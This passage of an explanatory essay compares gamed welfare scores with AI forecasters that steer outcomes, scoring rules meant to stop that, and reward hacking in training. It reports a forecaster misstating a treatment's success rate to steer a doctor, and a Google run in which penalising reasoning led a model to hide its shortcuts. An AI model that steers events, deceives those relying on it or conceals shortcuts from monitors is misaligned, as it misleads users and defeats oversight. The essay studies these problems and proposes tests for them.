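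Punishing wrong forecasts helps, but less than it does with households. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits that are more likely to catch larger distortions. If the expected penalty in the example is half the squared distance between the forecast and 0.4, the best forecast rises from 0 to 0.3. A penalty ten times larger raises it to 0.39, but no finite penalty raises it all the way to 0.4. This is because a forecaster can distort its forecast slightly, and the expected penalty for a tiny distortion is close to zero. A family can't partly hide its television, so a large enough penalty can stop it completely.

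Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and letting only the audits depend on the forecast, so that the forecaster gains nothing from a predictable event. This may work for an employee with a salary, but Chan points out it's unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The auditor also has to know what the honest forecast would have been.

Repeated updating gives better results if the forecaster treats the current probability as fixed each time. If its first forecast is 0, the event happens 20 percent of the time, so it next forecasts 0.2. That forecast raises the probability to 0.3, so the next forecast is 0.3, then 0.35, and eventually 0.4. This is the same as retraining a model until it is performatively stable. In the earlier example of exaggerated hardship, a program did better with the performatively optimal weight than with the stable one. For forecasts, however,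 Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable answer because people can rely on it.

A stable forecast is honest, but it can still be harmful. In one example, readers withdraw money from a bank when an AI system at a newspaper predicts a bank run. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent each match the probability of a run once they are published. Repeated updating settles at 10 percent if the first forecast is below 60, and at 90 percent if it is above. Both final forecasts are accurate and receive the same expected squared-error score, but the 90 percent forecast is much worse for the bank and its customers.

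*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose a large COVID-19 outbreak will happen unless the government imposes social distancing, which it will do only if a forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above one-half. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

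Even then, the forecaster may gain by influencing the response. In an example adapted from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a doctor chooses between a treatment that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment works only 20 percent of the time, the doctor chooses the worse one. The forecaster's expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.19, because the worse treatment's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, since the doctor never tries the better treatment.

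Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and the doctor considers only the most favorable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster gives the better treatment a 20 percent chance of success, another can truthfully report 50 percent, and the doctor chooses that treatment. The honest forecaster scores higher because its expected error is 0.25, while the dishonest one's is 0.34. A forecaster no longer gains by making outcomes more predictable, because that helps every forecaster equally.

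Hudson's main result assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one forecaster knows more than its rivals about the worse treatment, it could still gain by steering the doctor toward that treatment. In a toy environment, training models to compete in this way made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

Another solution, from Boeken and colleagues, is to score only the error in the forecast and ignore how unpredictable the event was. In the table, the penalty would be only 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and nothing for a forecast of 0.4. A program could estimate this error if the same forecast applied to two similar, independent events. It would subtract the forecast from each outcome and multiply the two differences, which gives (p − q)² on average. This isn't always possible, because many important events happen only once.

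How often AI systems will try to steer events is less certain than the mathematics. A model trained only on past records can't improve its training score by changing the events they describe. Hudson lists several ways the problem could still arise, including a model searching for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers keeping whichever models turn out to be most accurate in use. Developers could select for steering unintentionally, because a model that makes events easier to predict would look like a better forecaster.

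### When training scores an AI model

Developers also use scores to shape an AI model's behavior. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned high grades more common. A model can get a high grade through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can sometimes spot a shortcut by reading that reasoning.

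In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. If these features track the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 percent drop is much larger because it measures how often words related to hacking appeared, so it is weak evidence of how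 many shortcuts the model disclosed.

This resembles the case of televisions in Indonesia, where reported ownership fell but sales did not. Retailers' records revealed the difference in Indonesia, and the solutions themselves revealed it at Google. Google also did a similar run for comparison in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But this was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

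Families in Indonesia chose to hide their televisions because they thought it might help them. Training can produce the same result by making some behavior more common, even if the model doesn't know about the penalty or intend to avoid it. Suppose each round of training halves the number of openly discussed shortcuts and leaves the number of silent ones unchanged. If silent shortcuts start at 11.2 percent of the total, their share rises to 20 percent after one round and 34 percent after two.

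Secrecy can protect a poverty formula in a way that it can't protect a training score. A family that doesn't suspect a question matters has no reason to lie about it, but training pushes a model toward higher scores even if the model has no information about what the score contains. This continues for as long as the score is used in training, so behavior that is rare at first can become common. The difference isn't absolute, because a capable model may also work out how its developers score it and change its behavior deliberately.

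Written reasoning may be especially easy to change. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on the benchmark that measures this ability, and Google released the model before the benchmark existed.

The Kenyan method of putting less weight on behavior that is easy to change also suits AI training. Google's policy is not to penalize a model's written reasoning, which gives the reasoning a weight of zero. Developers can then use the reasoning to look for shortcuts, and penalize the ones they find in the solutions. In Indonesia, though, false answers about televisions spread to a survey that had no effect on benefits. Penalizing shortcuts in solutions might likewise make a model less open in its reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning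 directly.

Developers could look for such effects with the framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which measures how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common. This is closer to what they need than an estimate of how much effort a model would make to raise its score, because selection depends on how common a behavior is at the start and how much the score favors it, while households weigh benefits against costs.

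### Tests to run before and after deployment

Researchers found most of the problems in the welfare programs by looking for independent evidence or bunching, or by deliberately varying incentives. The same tests can help with AI systems, though each needs some adjustment.

| System | Independent evidence | Where to look for bunching | What to vary first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-based aid | Consumption survey of a random sample | Just on the eligible side of the cutoff | Small payments for changing phone use |
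| Hiring software | Supervised work tests | Just above the score needed for an interview | Access to an AI writing tool |
| Public forecasts | Outcomes when publication was randomly delayed | Usually nowhere | The forecasts that people see |
| Model in training | Inspection of finished solutions | Just past a pass mark | Penalties in short trial runs |

Independent evidence used to check a score has to stay out of that score. If an employer starts ranking applicants by an unsupervised coding test, applicants can use an LLM to complete it. Similarly, the verdicts of a tool that inspects AI-written code have to stay out of training, because training against them may produce shortcuts the tool can't detect. Checks also need to include some randomly chosen cases, because checking only the people the score selected misses those it wrongly rejected.

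A forecast can match the outcome because it helped cause it. The hospital's mortality model would look accurate if doctors withdrew treatment from everyone it predicted would die. The hospital also needs to know what would have happened without the prediction, perhaps by comparing similar patients whose doctors did and didn't see it. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating a model by how strongly its predictions influence outcomes and how serious the effects are, then using the ratings to decide how much human oversight it needs.

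Bunching is useful only where people or models can aim for a cutoff. If an AI model earns full marks for code that runs in under two seconds, a cluster of results at 1.99 seconds is worth investigating, though some of those programs may be honest attempts to meet the limit. LLM-written job applications may cause no cluster, because applicants rarely know their scores and the tools improve applications across the whole range. An employer would do better to compare the distribution of scores before and after the tools became common.

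Manipulation costs can be estimated in advance more simply than they were in Kenya. An employer could have an LLM rewrite 200 old applications without adding any qualifications, then count how many cross the interview threshold. A forecaster can estimate its own influence by comparing how often events happen after different forecasts. In the earlier example, the event happens 30 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.2 and 50 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.6, so the slope is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the self-consistent forecast is 0.4. About 100 cases at each forecast would usually be enough to detect the difference. But publishing forecasts known to be wrong would mislead people, so it is better to use past forecasts if they vary enough, after checking that the events were otherwise similar.

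Such estimates can quickly go out of date. An employer who measured how much effort it took to tailor a proposal in 2022 would have needed to measure it again in 2023.
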